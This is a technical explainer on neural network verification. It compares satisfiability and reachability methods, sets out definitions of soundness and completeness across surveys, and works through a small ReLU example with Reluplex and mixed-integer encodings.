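# Satisfiability and Reachability Methods in Neural Network Verification, and What Completeness Means

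## The verification question and its two formulations

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves over a whole region of inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Surveys often divide verifiers into two classes. Satisfiability methods search for an input that breaks the property, while reachability methods compute the set of outputs the network can produce and compare it with the set the property allows. Whether a verifier is complete (roughly, whether it always gets to the right answer eventually) is a separate matter from its class, although many surveys describe satisfiability methods as complete and reachability methods as incomplete.

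### Why testing cannot settle it

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. An image classifier is robust around a given image if no small change to that image alters the label it assigns. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A person still reads a 7 if the picture is slightly brighter or has a drip of ink in one corner, and the network should too. Small changes matter in other tasks as well, since light vandalism to a stop sign can make a self-driving car miss it.

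The obvious check is to run the network on many altered copies of the 7. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) reports that people have traditionally validated networks in much this way, by evaluating them on a large collection of inputs. But there are too many possible inputs to test them all. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel has only three options, slightly darker, unchanged or slightly brighter, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. If brightness can take any real value, there are infinitely many.

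A cleverer search can also miss errors. An adversarial attack uses the network's own gradients to steer an input towards a wrong label, and it often finds one quickly when random sampling would not. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to build networks that defeat such attacks by training 26 small networks to give a wrong label at certain chosen inputs and the right label at other inputs nearby. One attack they tried was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the most damaging direction while keeping it inside the allowed region. They ran it for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starts. They also ran AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks. Of the planted errors, 206 escaped every attack.

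Each planted error occupied a tiny part of the input region. In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance from each planted error to the nearest correctly classified input. The distances averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, in regions that extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. These networks are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary networks contain such errors, but they show that a long and competent search can miss an error that exists.

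### Networks and properties

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. That function is the activation function, and the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

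With x for the input and h_i for the values that leave layer i, the whole computation is

h_0 = x,  h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i),

where training has fixed the weights W_i and the biases b_i. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. The letter f stands for the function from input to output.

A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. An activation pattern lists which ReLUs in a network are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and these steps combine into a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with at most one formula per pattern.

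There can be up to 2^n patches, because n ReLUs have up to 2^n patterns, as Marzari points out in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*. This growth is the main reason exact answers can take so much computation. Many patterns may be impossible because no input produces them, and others drop out once the inputs are restricted. Marzari calls a ReLU unstable if its input can be either positive or negative over the inputs under consideration. A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero needs no case distinction.

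What should one prove about such a function? For an ordinary program the natural goal is functional correctness, which means that the code computes exactly the mathematical function it was meant to compute. Albarghouthi calls this goal unrealistic for deep learning, since nobody can write down the mathematical function that recognises a cat. (If someone could, there would be little need for the network.) Verification therefore works with partial requirements, each of which is a pair of sets. X contains the inputs under consideration and Y contains the outputs allowed for them. The property (X, Y) holds if

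x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

For the handwritten 7, let c be the original image, and suppose the network scores each digit and outputs the one with the highest score. Then X is the set of images in which every pixel differs from the same pixel in c by at most some ε, and Y is the set of score vectors in which the score for 7 is higher than the other nine. Albarghouthi's version uses ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

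The same form covers requirements that have nothing to do with robustness. A much-studied example is a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. One of its properties has as X all situations where the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while one's own aircraft is moving fast, and as Y all outputs where the score for "do nothing" is below 1,500. (In this network the lowest score wins, so a low score favours doing nothing.)

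A proof covers only the pair (X, Y). If the network labels the original 7 as a 1, proving that the label never changes near that image shows only that the error is stable. A proof about brightness does not cover rotation unless the rotated images lie in X. Albarghouthi is among those who think that choosing the right property is harder than verifying it.

### Two ways to put the question

In the satisfiability formulation, the question is whether a bad input exists:

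Is there an x in X with f(x) outside Y?

An input x in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. A satisfiability method looks for one by writing down three groups of constraints (the input lies in X, the values inside the network obey the network's equations, and the output lies outside Y) and searching for values that meet them all. The name comes from logic, where a set of constraints is satisfiable if some choice of values meets all of them.

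In the reachability formulation, the question is about a set. The reachable set R(X, f) contains every output that the network produces from inputs in X:

R(X, f) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

and one wants to know whether it fits inside the allowed outputs:

Is R(X, f) a subset of Y?

Two lines show that these questions are equivalent:

Let R(X, f) be the set of outputs that a network f produces on inputs from a set X, and let Y be the set of allowed outputs. The condition R(X, f) ⊆ Y holds exactly when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, or equivalently, when there is no x in X with f(x) outside Y.

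The step on the top line only unpacks the definition of R(X, f), and the step below it restates "all of them do" as "none of them fails to". Neither step assumes anything about ReLUs or layers, so the equivalence holds for every network and every property. Satisfiability and reachability methods therefore answer the same question but compute the answer differently. If two verifiers from different classes give opposite answers for the same f and (X, Y), one of them is wrong.

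The terms used in satisfiability methods are often confusing because the constraints describe a failure of the property. A solver returns "SAT" if it finds values that meet all the constraints, which means that a counterexample exists and the property is violated. "UNSAT" means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. The annual competition for verifiers follows this convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers read each specification as the definition of a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

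The letter Y can mislead in the same way. Marzari defines a single verification problem in both formulations, but Y is the negation of the desired property in his satisfiability version and the set of desired outputs in his reachability version. His running example is a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1, which should never output a negative number. For the satisfiability version, he sets Y to "the output is below 0". The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the answer is SAT and the network violates the property. From here on, Y means the set of allowed outputs.

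A search that ends in SAT normally produces a concrete input, which anyone can check by running the network once. A reachable set that extends outside Y proves a violation but doesn't identify the input responsible unless someone traces the offending output back. However, once an exact reachable set has been computed for a given X, it can be used to settle the question for every Y, while a search for a counterexample to one Y may have to start over for the next.

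### Sound, complete and "unknown"

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is violated. This definition constrains only one of the three answers because a mistaken "holds" may lead to a faulty network being used in an aircraft, whereas a mistaken "violated" wastes a few hours of someone's time.

A verifier is complete for a stated class of problems if, given enough time and memory, it correctly returns "holds" or "violated" for every problem in the class. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives a similar definition, in which a complete algorithm produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in a finite amount of time. The class might be ReLU networks with sets X and Y that a few linear inequalities can describe, and the guarantee does not cover a network outside it. The definition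 also sets no limit on time or memory, so a complete verifier may run for a week and give no answer if you stop it after an hour.

Two trivial verifiers show the difference between soundness and completeness. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never returns "holds" for a violated property, but incomplete, because it never settles whether a property holds. A verifier that always returns "holds" is unsound, because it also returns "holds" for violated properties. It is incomplete under the definition above, but complete under the one in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which requires only that an algorithm identify every true property as true.

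Ordinary testing can be described in the same terms. A program might run the network on a million inputs from X, answer "violated" if any output falls outside Y, and answer "unknown" otherwise. This program is sound and useful, but incomplete. If it answered "holds" instead of "unknown", it would be unsound, and the 206 planted errors in SoundnessBench would expose that mistake.

Verifiers can also answer "unknown", usually because they give up some precision for speed. Instead of the exact reachable set, a verifier can compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable output and perhaps some outputs that the network never produces. If this larger set fits inside Y, so does the reachable set, and the verifier can safely answer "holds". If part of the larger set lies outside Y, that part may contain outputs the network can produce, or it may be an artefact of the approximation.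 *FAME* (2026) describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both ReLUs are unstable, since x and x − 0.5 each change sign somewhere in the interval. Two ReLUs allow four activation patterns. ReLU(x) is on when x is above 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is on when x is above 0.5. No input can switch on ReLU(x − 0.5) while ReLU(x) is off, because x would have to be above 0.5 and at most 0. That leaves three patterns:

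| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Output z | Outputs reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 only |
| 0 < x ≤ 0.5 | on | off | x | above 0, up to 0.5 |
| 0.5 < x ≤ 1 | on | on | x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x | from 0 to just below 0.5 |

The graph is flat at zero, rises to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and returns to zero at x = 1. Together, the three rows give the exact reachable set, [0, 0.5].

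Three upper bounds on z make good test queries for this network, since they put the edge of Y beyond, on and inside the edge of the reachable set:

| Query | Inputs that break it | Is [0, 0.5] inside Y? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≤ 0.6 | none (UNSAT) | yes, with 0.1 to spare | holds |
| z ≤ 0.5 | none (UNSAT) | yes, exactly | holds |
| z ≤ 0.4 | every x between 0.4 and 0.6 (SAT) | no | violated, for instance at x = 0.5 |

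For a satisfiability method, the query z ≤ 0.4 turns into a list of constraints. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, encode a one-neuron network by splitting its ReLU into two cases, and the same treatment works here, with p and q for the outputs of the two ReLUs:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- either x > 0 and p = x, or x ≤ 0 and p = 0
- either x > 0.5 and q = x − 0.5, or x ≤ 0.5 and q = 0
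- z = p − 2q
- z > 0.4

The values x = 0.5, p = 0.5, q = 0 and z = 0.5 satisfy every line, so the answer is SAT. If the last line were z > 0.6 instead, no values would satisfy every line. One can confirm this by checking every combination of "either" and "or", since these combinations are the activation patterns.

In practice a user would not write out the network's equations. VNN-LIB is a standard language for verification queries, in which the query describes only the inputs and outputs and the network stays in its own file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a query as satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true, and as unsatisfiable otherwise. Apart from a line that states the version, the query z ≤ 0.4 would look like this:

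```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Z real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Z[0] 0.4))
```

With the type "real", the verifier can treat the network as a function on the real numbers, even though a computer will run it with rounded arithmetic.

Testing can easily miss violations even here. At the seven evenly spaced inputs −1, −2/3, −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the largest output is 1/3, so z ≤ 0.4 passes every test, yet a tenth of the interval violates it. Only a thousandth of the interval violates the bound z ≤ 0.499, and even 1,000 uniformly random tests would miss all of those inputs about 37% of the time.

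Over-approximation has a different problem, which is that its bounds can be too loose to decide whether a property holds. Suppose a verifier correctly establishes only that z lies between 0 and 0.55. This proves z ≤ 0.6. For z ≤ 0.5, the verifier must answer "unknown" even though the property holds, because its interval includes values such as 0.52. It must also answer "unknown" for z ≤ 0.4, which is false, unless it tests some inputs and finds a counterexample.

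Satisfiability methods also need particular care with the query z ≤ 0.5. No input satisfies its negation, z > 0.5, but x = 0.5 satisfies z ≥ 0.5, so writing ≥ instead of > by mistake changes the answer from UNSAT to SAT. A numerical tolerance can have the same effect. If a checker accepts anything within 0.0001 of the bound, it accepts x = 0.5 as a counterexample even though the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe this problem in earlier editions of the competition, where a tolerance could make an unsatisfiable problem satisfiable and two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a near miss of this kind no longer counts as evidence against a verifier that answered "unsat".

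## How surveys classify verifiers and define completeness

Satisfiability and reachability are two formulations of the same question, and some surveys classify verifiers by which one they use. Other surveys classify them by the kind of solver they call or the strength of the guarantee they give. The same verifier can therefore appear under different headings in different surveys, and the meaning of "complete" varies slightly between them.

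### What each survey sorts by

Marzari classifies verifiers by whether they pose verification as a satisfiability or a reachability problem. The satisfiability methods include the programs Reluplex and Marabou. The reachability methods pass a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. He presents these as a way around the computational demands of constraint solving, which can exhaust time or memory even on moderately sized networks.

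Landers and Doryab use two similar classes, but they sort by how exactly a verifier represents the network as well as by which problem it solves. Constraint-based verifiers encode the network as exact conditions for a solver. Abstraction-based verifiers evaluate the network on whole sets of inputs at once, and Landers and Doryab include over-approximation in their description of this class.

Liu and colleagues start from three ideas, of which reachability is one. Optimisation treats the network's equations as constraints in an optimisation problem and tries to break the property that way. Search divides the problem into cases, such as pieces of the input region or activation patterns, and looks for a case that breaks the property. Search usually needs reachability or optimisation to tell it where to look, so the survey ends up with five categories:

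- reachability
- primal optimisation, which encodes the network's constraints directly
- dual optimisation, which simplifies the constraints at the price of a more complicated objective
- search and reachability
- search and optimisation

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give two classifications. One goes by core algorithm (constraint solving, search, global optimisation or over-approximation), and they warn that the borders may not be strict. The other, which organises their review, goes by the guarantee a verifier provides:

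- A deterministic guarantee states exactly whether the property holds.
- A one-sided guarantee bounds some quantity, such as the largest output, from above or from below. This can be enough to prove a property.
- A converging guarantee has both an upper and a lower bound, which tighten as the verifier runs.
- A statistical guarantee gives a probability that the property holds.

A verifier whose bounds converge to the exact value can still fall just short of completeness. Suppose that after k steps a verifier has bounded the largest output of the example network z = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0.5 − 2^(−k) and 0.5 + 2^(−k). Four steps are enough to prove z ≤ 0.6 and disprove z ≤ 0.4, because 2^(−4) is 0.0625 and each threshold is 0.1 away from the true maximum. But the verifier never proves z ≤ 0.5, which is also true, because its upper bound always stays slightly above 0.5.

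*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) sorts verifiers largely by solver technology. Its groups are mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), satisfiability (SAT) and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), geometric and reachability methods, other optimisation methods, and a remainder. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. A MILP solver optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers, and each ReLU has a 0-or-1 variable that indicates whether it is on.

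*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) introduces the same three kinds of solver, but its table of the literature has network types as rows and properties as columns. Reluplex, for instance, appears in the row for networks made only of ReLUs. All the approaches it covers encode the network as constraints, so the table does not include methods that only propagate sets.

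### Five verifiers in five schemes

The table below classifies five well-known verifiers: Reluplex, BaB, ReluVal, AI2 and ExactReach. BaB uses branch and bound, splitting a problem into parts and bounding the output on each. ReluVal propagates intervals and repeatedly halves the input region to tighten the result. AI2 propagates simple shapes that over-approximate the reachable set. ExactReach computes the reachable set of a ReLU network exactly, as a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides). The entries for Marzari and for Landers and Doryab come from applying their definitions to each verifier. The other entries are the surveys' own classifications.

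| Verifier | Marzari | Landers and Doryab | Liu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, by guarantee | Tran and Xiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | satisfiability | constraint-based | search and optimisation | deterministic | SAT and SMT |
| BaB | unclear | unclear | search and optimisation | deterministic | other methods |
| ReluVal | reachability | abstraction-based | search and reachability | one-sided | reachability |
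| AI2 | reachability | abstraction-based | reachability | one-sided | reachability |
| ExactReach | reachability | no place | reachability | not listed | reachability |

Reluplex and AI2 are easy to classify under every scheme. But ExactReach fits neither of the classes that Landers and Doryab describe, because it propagates sets without approximation.

Branch and bound (BaB) is harder to classify, and the surveys disagree about both its category and its guarantees. Huang and colleagues list it among the MILP methods with a deterministic guarantee. They also report the claim, from the paper that introduced BaB, that SAT, SMT and MILP verifiers are all special cases of it. Tran and Xiang put BaB under "other methods" and describe a version that treats the network as a general nonlinear function. They see no guarantee that this version converges to a solution.

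Surveys also disagree about how to classify Sherlock. It alternates between a quick local search, which follows the network's gradient to a high or low output, and a MILP query that checks whether any input gives a more extreme output. Huang and colleagues classify its guarantee as deterministic, while Liu and colleagues call it incomplete.

Surveys also use the word "reachability" in different senses, so two surveys may give nearly opposite lists of reachability tools. Huang and colleagues use it for the property that the reachable set equals Y, which is stricter than the usual requirement that the set fit inside Y. The example network has the reachable set [0, 0.5], so Y = [0, 0.6] meets the usual requirement but not the stricter one, because no input produces 0.6. An over-approximation can show that every output lies in Y, but it can't show that the network produces every value in Y. In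 Huang and colleagues' comparison, Reluplex can therefore verify reachability and AI2 can't, although other surveys treat AI2 as a standard example of a reachability method.

### The shortcut from class to completeness

Readers who want to know whether a tool always reaches an answer cannot safely assume that satisfiability methods are complete and reachability methods are incomplete. Landers and Doryab state a version of this assumption, calling constraint-based techniques "exact but inefficient" and abstraction-based ones "efficient but not complete".

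Marzari is more careful, describing satisfiability tools as generally sound and complete and saying only that reachability "may sacrifice completeness". But he still leans towards the shortcut in his definitions. He defines a network as safe if and only if R(X, f) ⊆ Y, while his list of symbols describes R(X, f) as an over-approximated reachable set. The definition is correct only if R(X, f) is the exact set, because the "only if" direction fails when an over-approximation extends outside Y even though the property holds.

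Liu and colleagues don't take the shortcut. They write of ExactReach: "As there is no over-approximation, this method is sound and complete." AI2, in the same category, is incomplete. Two of their other categories are also mixed:

- Under primal optimisation, NSVerify encodes every ReLU exactly and is complete. ILP linearises the network around one reference input and considers only that linear piece, so it is incomplete.
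- Under search and optimisation, Reluplex and Planet are complete, while Sherlock is not.

The shortcut fails for satisfiability methods too, as a small change to the constraints for the example network shows. Suppose the query is z ≤ 0.6, which holds, and p and q are again the outputs of the two ReLUs. The exact constraints for p are "either x > 0 and p = x, or x ≤ 0 and p = 0". If we replace them with the weaker constraint 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, which is true for every x between −1 and 1, the solver can choose x = 0.5, p = 1 and q = 0. This gives z = 1, which satisfies the negated property z > 0.6. But the real network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so this is not a counterexample. The verifier has to answer "unknown" even though the property holds, so it is incomplete. It is still sound, because if the weakened constraints have no solution, the exact ones have none either.

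Huang and colleagues describe a 2010 verifier of this kind by Pulina and Tacchella, for networks whose activation function is a smooth curve. It encloses the curve between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds and gives the result to an SMT solver. If the solver finds no violation, the real network is safe. If it finds one, the violation may be spurious, in which case the verifier refines the bounds and tries again. Pulina and Tacchella tested it on networks with fewer than ten neurons.

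A verifier is incomplete if it uses an approximation whose error it never removes, and both satisfiability and reachability methods can do this. Several current tools approximate first and then remove the error by splitting the problem. The shortcut of calling satisfiability methods complete and reachability methods incomplete is popular because it fits many tools. The best-known constraint solvers keep every ReLU exact, while reachability tools for larger networks have often over-approximated because exact reachable sets take a lot of computation. In ExactReach, for example, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer.

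### What "complete" means from one source to the next

Liu and colleagues define completeness in two ways. In their introduction, they call an algorithm complete if it correctly answers "holds" whenever the property holds. Their formal definition instead requires that the solver never answer "unknown" and that every "violated" answer be correct. They treat termination, which means always finishing in finitely many steps, as a separate property.

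*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, by contrast, includes termination in its definition, so a complete algorithm must produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Huang and colleagues use the term "Boolean guarantee" for a similar notion, in which a verifier can affirm a property that holds and return a counterexample otherwise.

These definitions sound interchangeable, but a few imaginary verifiers separate them. The table assumes that a correct "holds" always comes with a proof.

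| If the property holds | If it is violated | Sound? | "Holds" for every true property? | No "unknown" and no false "violated"? | Proof or counterexample in finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "holds" | "holds" | no | yes | yes | no |
| "holds" | "unknown" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "holds" | runs forever | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "holds" | "violated", with no input | yes | yes | yes | no |
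| "holds" | "violated", with an input | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A verifier that always answers "holds" satisfies both definitions of completeness from Liu and colleagues, so neither is much use without soundness. The formal definition also needs termination, because a program that runs forever on every problem technically counts as both sound and complete. It never answers "unknown" and never wrongly answers "violated".

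The definitions nearly agree if the verifier must also be sound and always halt. Suppose such a verifier answers "holds" for every true property. Soundness prevents it from answering "holds" when the property is violated. Any other answer, even "unknown", means that the property is violated, because a true property would have received "holds". The verifier therefore decides every problem, although it may not give a counterexample. Similarly, under the formal definition, a verifier that always halts, never answers "unknown" and never wrongly answers "violated" must answer "holds" for every true property.

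When a verifier reports a violation without a counterexample, finding one is easier in theory than in practice. Suppose the inputs form a box and Y includes its boundary, as in z ≤ 0.4. Because a ReLU network is continuous, all inputs in the box that are close enough to a violating input also violate the property. Trying finer and finer grids will therefore eventually find a violation. In the example network, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 all give z = 0, but the next grid includes x = 0.5, which violates z ≤ 0.4. For an image with 784 pixels, this search would be hopeless because a grid with only two values per pixel already has 2^784 points. Whether "complete" includes a counterexample therefore matters to a user who has to repair a network.

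A "violated" answer without a counterexample is also doubtful because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the solver may only have found that its over-approximation reaches outside Y. Given the bounds [0, 0.55] for the example network, such a solver would report that z ≤ 0.5 is violated, and it would still count as sound.

Marzari uses "soundness" and "completeness" differently. In his account of satisfiability tools, a tool is sound if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, and complete if it correctly concludes that there are none when none exist. A tool that meets both requirements always gets the right answer, so it is what others call sound and complete, but his "soundness" alone is a different requirement from the usual one.

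A reachability method that computes the bounds [0, 0.55] and answers "unknown" to z ≤ 0.4 is sound in the usual sense, because it has not answered "holds" for a violated property. It is unsound in Marzari's sense, since a counterexample exists and the method has not found it. Yet shortly afterwards he says that reachability methods with over-approximation allow "scalable and sound verification", which is true only in the usual sense of "sound".

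The two senses coincide for a verifier that always halts with either "holds" or "violated". If a counterexample exists, such a verifier avoids a false "holds" exactly when it answers "violated" (whether it also returns the counterexample is the issue discussed above). The senses differ for a verifier that can answer "unknown" or run forever, so confusing them does little harm in a discussion of Reluplex but more in a discussion of AI2.

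### What a claim of completeness has to specify

A claim that a verifier is complete is usable only if it specifies the networks, properties and arithmetic it covers, and includes the assumption of unlimited time and memory. One such claim is that a verifier is complete for feedforward ReLU networks over the real numbers, when X and Y are given by finitely many linear inequalities and time and memory are unlimited.

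The network class matters because many complete methods rely on the ReLU's two linear pieces. Liu and colleagues list Reluplex and ExactReach for ReLU networks only, while Planet accepts any piecewise linear activation. In the table by Leofante and colleagues, the row for deep networks with no restriction on the type of unit has a single entry. Sometimes a rewriting step extends the class. The identity

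max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

turns a unit that picks the larger of two numbers into a ReLU, so a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks can handle such units as well.

Liu and colleagues assume that the input set X is a polytope and that the output set Y is either a polytope or the complement of one. The inputs within a given Euclidean distance of an image form a ball, which is not a polytope. Polytopes can cover the ball as closely as desired, and a proof for the cover also holds for the ball. But a counterexample may lie inside the cover but outside the ball, which leaves the question about the ball open. A verifier that is complete for polytopes is therefore not necessarily complete for balls.

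Several requirements on the output are easier to handle, because extra layers can merge them into one. To check that the example network satisfies 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, one adds layers that compute max(z − 0.5, −z) and checks whether the result is ever above zero. Other requirements have a different form. Leofante and colleagues discuss equivalence, which holds when two networks give the same output on the same inputs. A completeness claim about one network and a pair (X, Y) does not cover equivalence until someone encodes it in that form.

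Proofs of completeness usually treat the network as a function on the real numbers, while the solver and the deployed network both round their results. Huang and colleagues warn that most state-of-the-art constraint solvers that use floating-point arithmetic find only approximate solutions, so they may wrongly report constraints as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Liu and colleagues exclude rounding in the verification algorithm from their survey, so a method they call complete may still give wrong answers when run.

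Users notice the assumption of unlimited time and memory first. ExactReach, for example, is complete but "does not scale", according to Liu and colleagues.

Soundness and completeness can also depend on the implementation, so it helps to name the one being described. According to Liu and colleagues, the original implementation of DLV, a verifier that searches for adversarial inputs layer by layer, is always complete but is sound only under an assumption about its search tree. Their own reimplementation is sound but incomplete.

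## Reluplex and Marabou: complete verification by constraint solving

Reluplex is the usual example of a complete satisfiability method. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Reluplex* and used it on networks with 300 ReLUs, at a time when other dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Its successor, Marabou, is still in use, and researchers in this line of work have increasingly adopted techniques from SAT solvers.

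### From a network to constraints

The weighted sums in each layer are linear equations, which a solver can use directly. The only nonlinear constraints are the either-or conditions for the ReLUs. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output. In the example network, the first ReLU's input is x and the second's is b = x − 0.5. Their outputs are p and q, as before. The either-or conditions are then p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(b), and the network's output is z = p − 2q. For the query z ≤ 0.6, the remaining constraints are the input set −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the negated property z > 0.6.

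Fixing an activation pattern makes the either-or conditions linear too. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that each linear piece of the network is a polyhedron. Finding a counterexample within one piece is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

The simplest complete method therefore solves one linear program per pattern, so the example network needs four. With both ReLUs off, z is 0. With only the first on, or with both on, z is at most 0.5. No input switches on only the second, so that program is infeasible. None of the four programs has a solution with z above 0.6, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. With 300 ReLUs there would be 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues point out that a general SMT solver can end up enumerating patterns this way, in practice as well as in theory, if it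 receives each ReLU as an ordinary "or".

### Simplex, repair and splitting

Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into active and inactive cases for as long as possible. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and can temporarily violate the ReLU constraints while it searches for a solution.

Simplex divides the variables into "non-basic" ones, which it can change directly, and "basic" ones, whose values the equations then determine. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex rearranges an equation to swap it with a non-basic variable, a step called a pivot, and then moves it back within bounds. If no non-basic variable in the equation can move in the direction that would help without leaving its own bounds, the basic variable cannot reach its bound, and the linear constraints have no solution.

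Reluplex adds a repair step to simplex. When all variables are within bounds but some ReLU's output doesn't match its input, Reluplex changes one of the two so that they match. This may push other variables out of bounds, which simplex then has to correct.

To disprove the false property z ≤ 0.4, the solver can search for a point with z ≥ 0.45 instead of z > 0.4, because plain simplex works with ≥ and ≤. One possible run starts from x = p = q = 0, which makes b = −0.5 and z = 0.

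1. The value of z is too low. Reluplex rewrites z = p − 2q as p = z + 2q and sets z to 0.45, so p becomes 0.45.
2. All bounds hold, but p should be ReLU(0) = 0. Reluplex repairs the mismatch by raising x to 0.45, and b becomes −0.05.
3. Now p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(b) = 0, so every constraint holds. The answer is SAT, with the counterexample x = 0.45.

Reluplex did not have to split either ReLU into separate on and off cases. The worked example by Katz and colleagues, which uses a different network with two ReLUs, also ends without a split.

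For the true property z ≤ 0.6, the same steps never terminate. The solver looks for a point with z ≥ 0.6 and reaches z = p = x = 0.6. This makes b = 0.1, so q has to rise from 0 to 0.1. But p = z + 2q, so p rises to 0.8 and x has to follow. Now b is 0.3 and q has to rise to 0.3, which pushes p to 1.2. Since x is at most 1, p can't exceed 1 either, so simplex lowers q to 0.2 to bring p back to 1. The next repair raises x to 1, which makes b = 0.5, so q has to rise to 0.5 and p exceeds 1 again. Simplex lowers q again, and the cycle repeats.

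Reluplex breaks such a loop with a split. It picks a ReLU and considers two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU once they had repaired it five times, a number they chose by trial. A split on the second ReLU settles the example:

- If it is off, then x ≤ 0.5 and q = 0. So z = p, which is at most 0.5.
- If it is on, then x ≥ 0.5. The first ReLU must be on as well, so z = 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

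Neither case allows z ≥ 0.6, so one split is enough, whereas the simplest method needed four linear programs. In the second case, the bound on x fixed the first ReLU without a further split. Katz and colleagues found this kind of deduction extremely useful, and often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others.

### Why Reluplex is complete

A SAT answer is correct because the solver stops only when its values satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU condition.

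An UNSAT answer is sound because no step can lose a counterexample. Pivots rearrange equations without changing their solutions. Tighter bounds follow from the equations and earlier bounds. When the solver splits on a ReLU, any counterexample satisfies at least one of the two cases, since the ReLU's input is always at least 0 or at most 0. If every case is impossible, no counterexample exists.

The search always terminates if simplex chooses its pivots by a suitable rule. The solver repairs each ReLU only a fixed number of times before splitting on it, and the split settles whether that ReLU is active or inactive for the rest of the branch. A network with n ReLUs therefore allows at most n nested splits, after which only linear constraints remain, and simplex handles these in finitely many steps.

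Katz and colleagues call their set of rules complete if some sequence of steps always leads to an answer, and they deal with termination separately. The rules alone would permit the endless repairs in the example, so completeness in the sense of the previous section, a correct answer for every problem in the class, also requires the limit on repairs.

The proof for Reluplex covers ReLU networks with linear constraints on their inputs and outputs, and it assumes exact arithmetic. The implementation used floating-point numbers for speed, and its developers say their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

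### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer solver can make the same case distinctions. Suppose a ReLU has input a and output h, and that a lies in [l, u] with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u·d,  h ≤ a − l(1 − d)

With d = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ a. Combined with h ≥ a, this gives h = a, and since h ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and the ReLU is on. With d = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Combined with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and since h ≥ a, a ≤ 0 and the ReLU is off. The remaining inequality in each case, h ≤ u when the ReLU is on and a ≥ l when it is off, already holds, so the encoding is exact.

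For the example network, x lies in [−1, 1] and x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so the constraints are:

- p ≥ 0, p ≥ x, p ≤ d₁, p ≤ x + (1 − d₁)
- q ≥ 0, q ≥ x − 0.5, q ≤ 0.5·d₂, q ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − d₂)
- z = p − 2q, with d₁ and d₂ equal to 0 or 1

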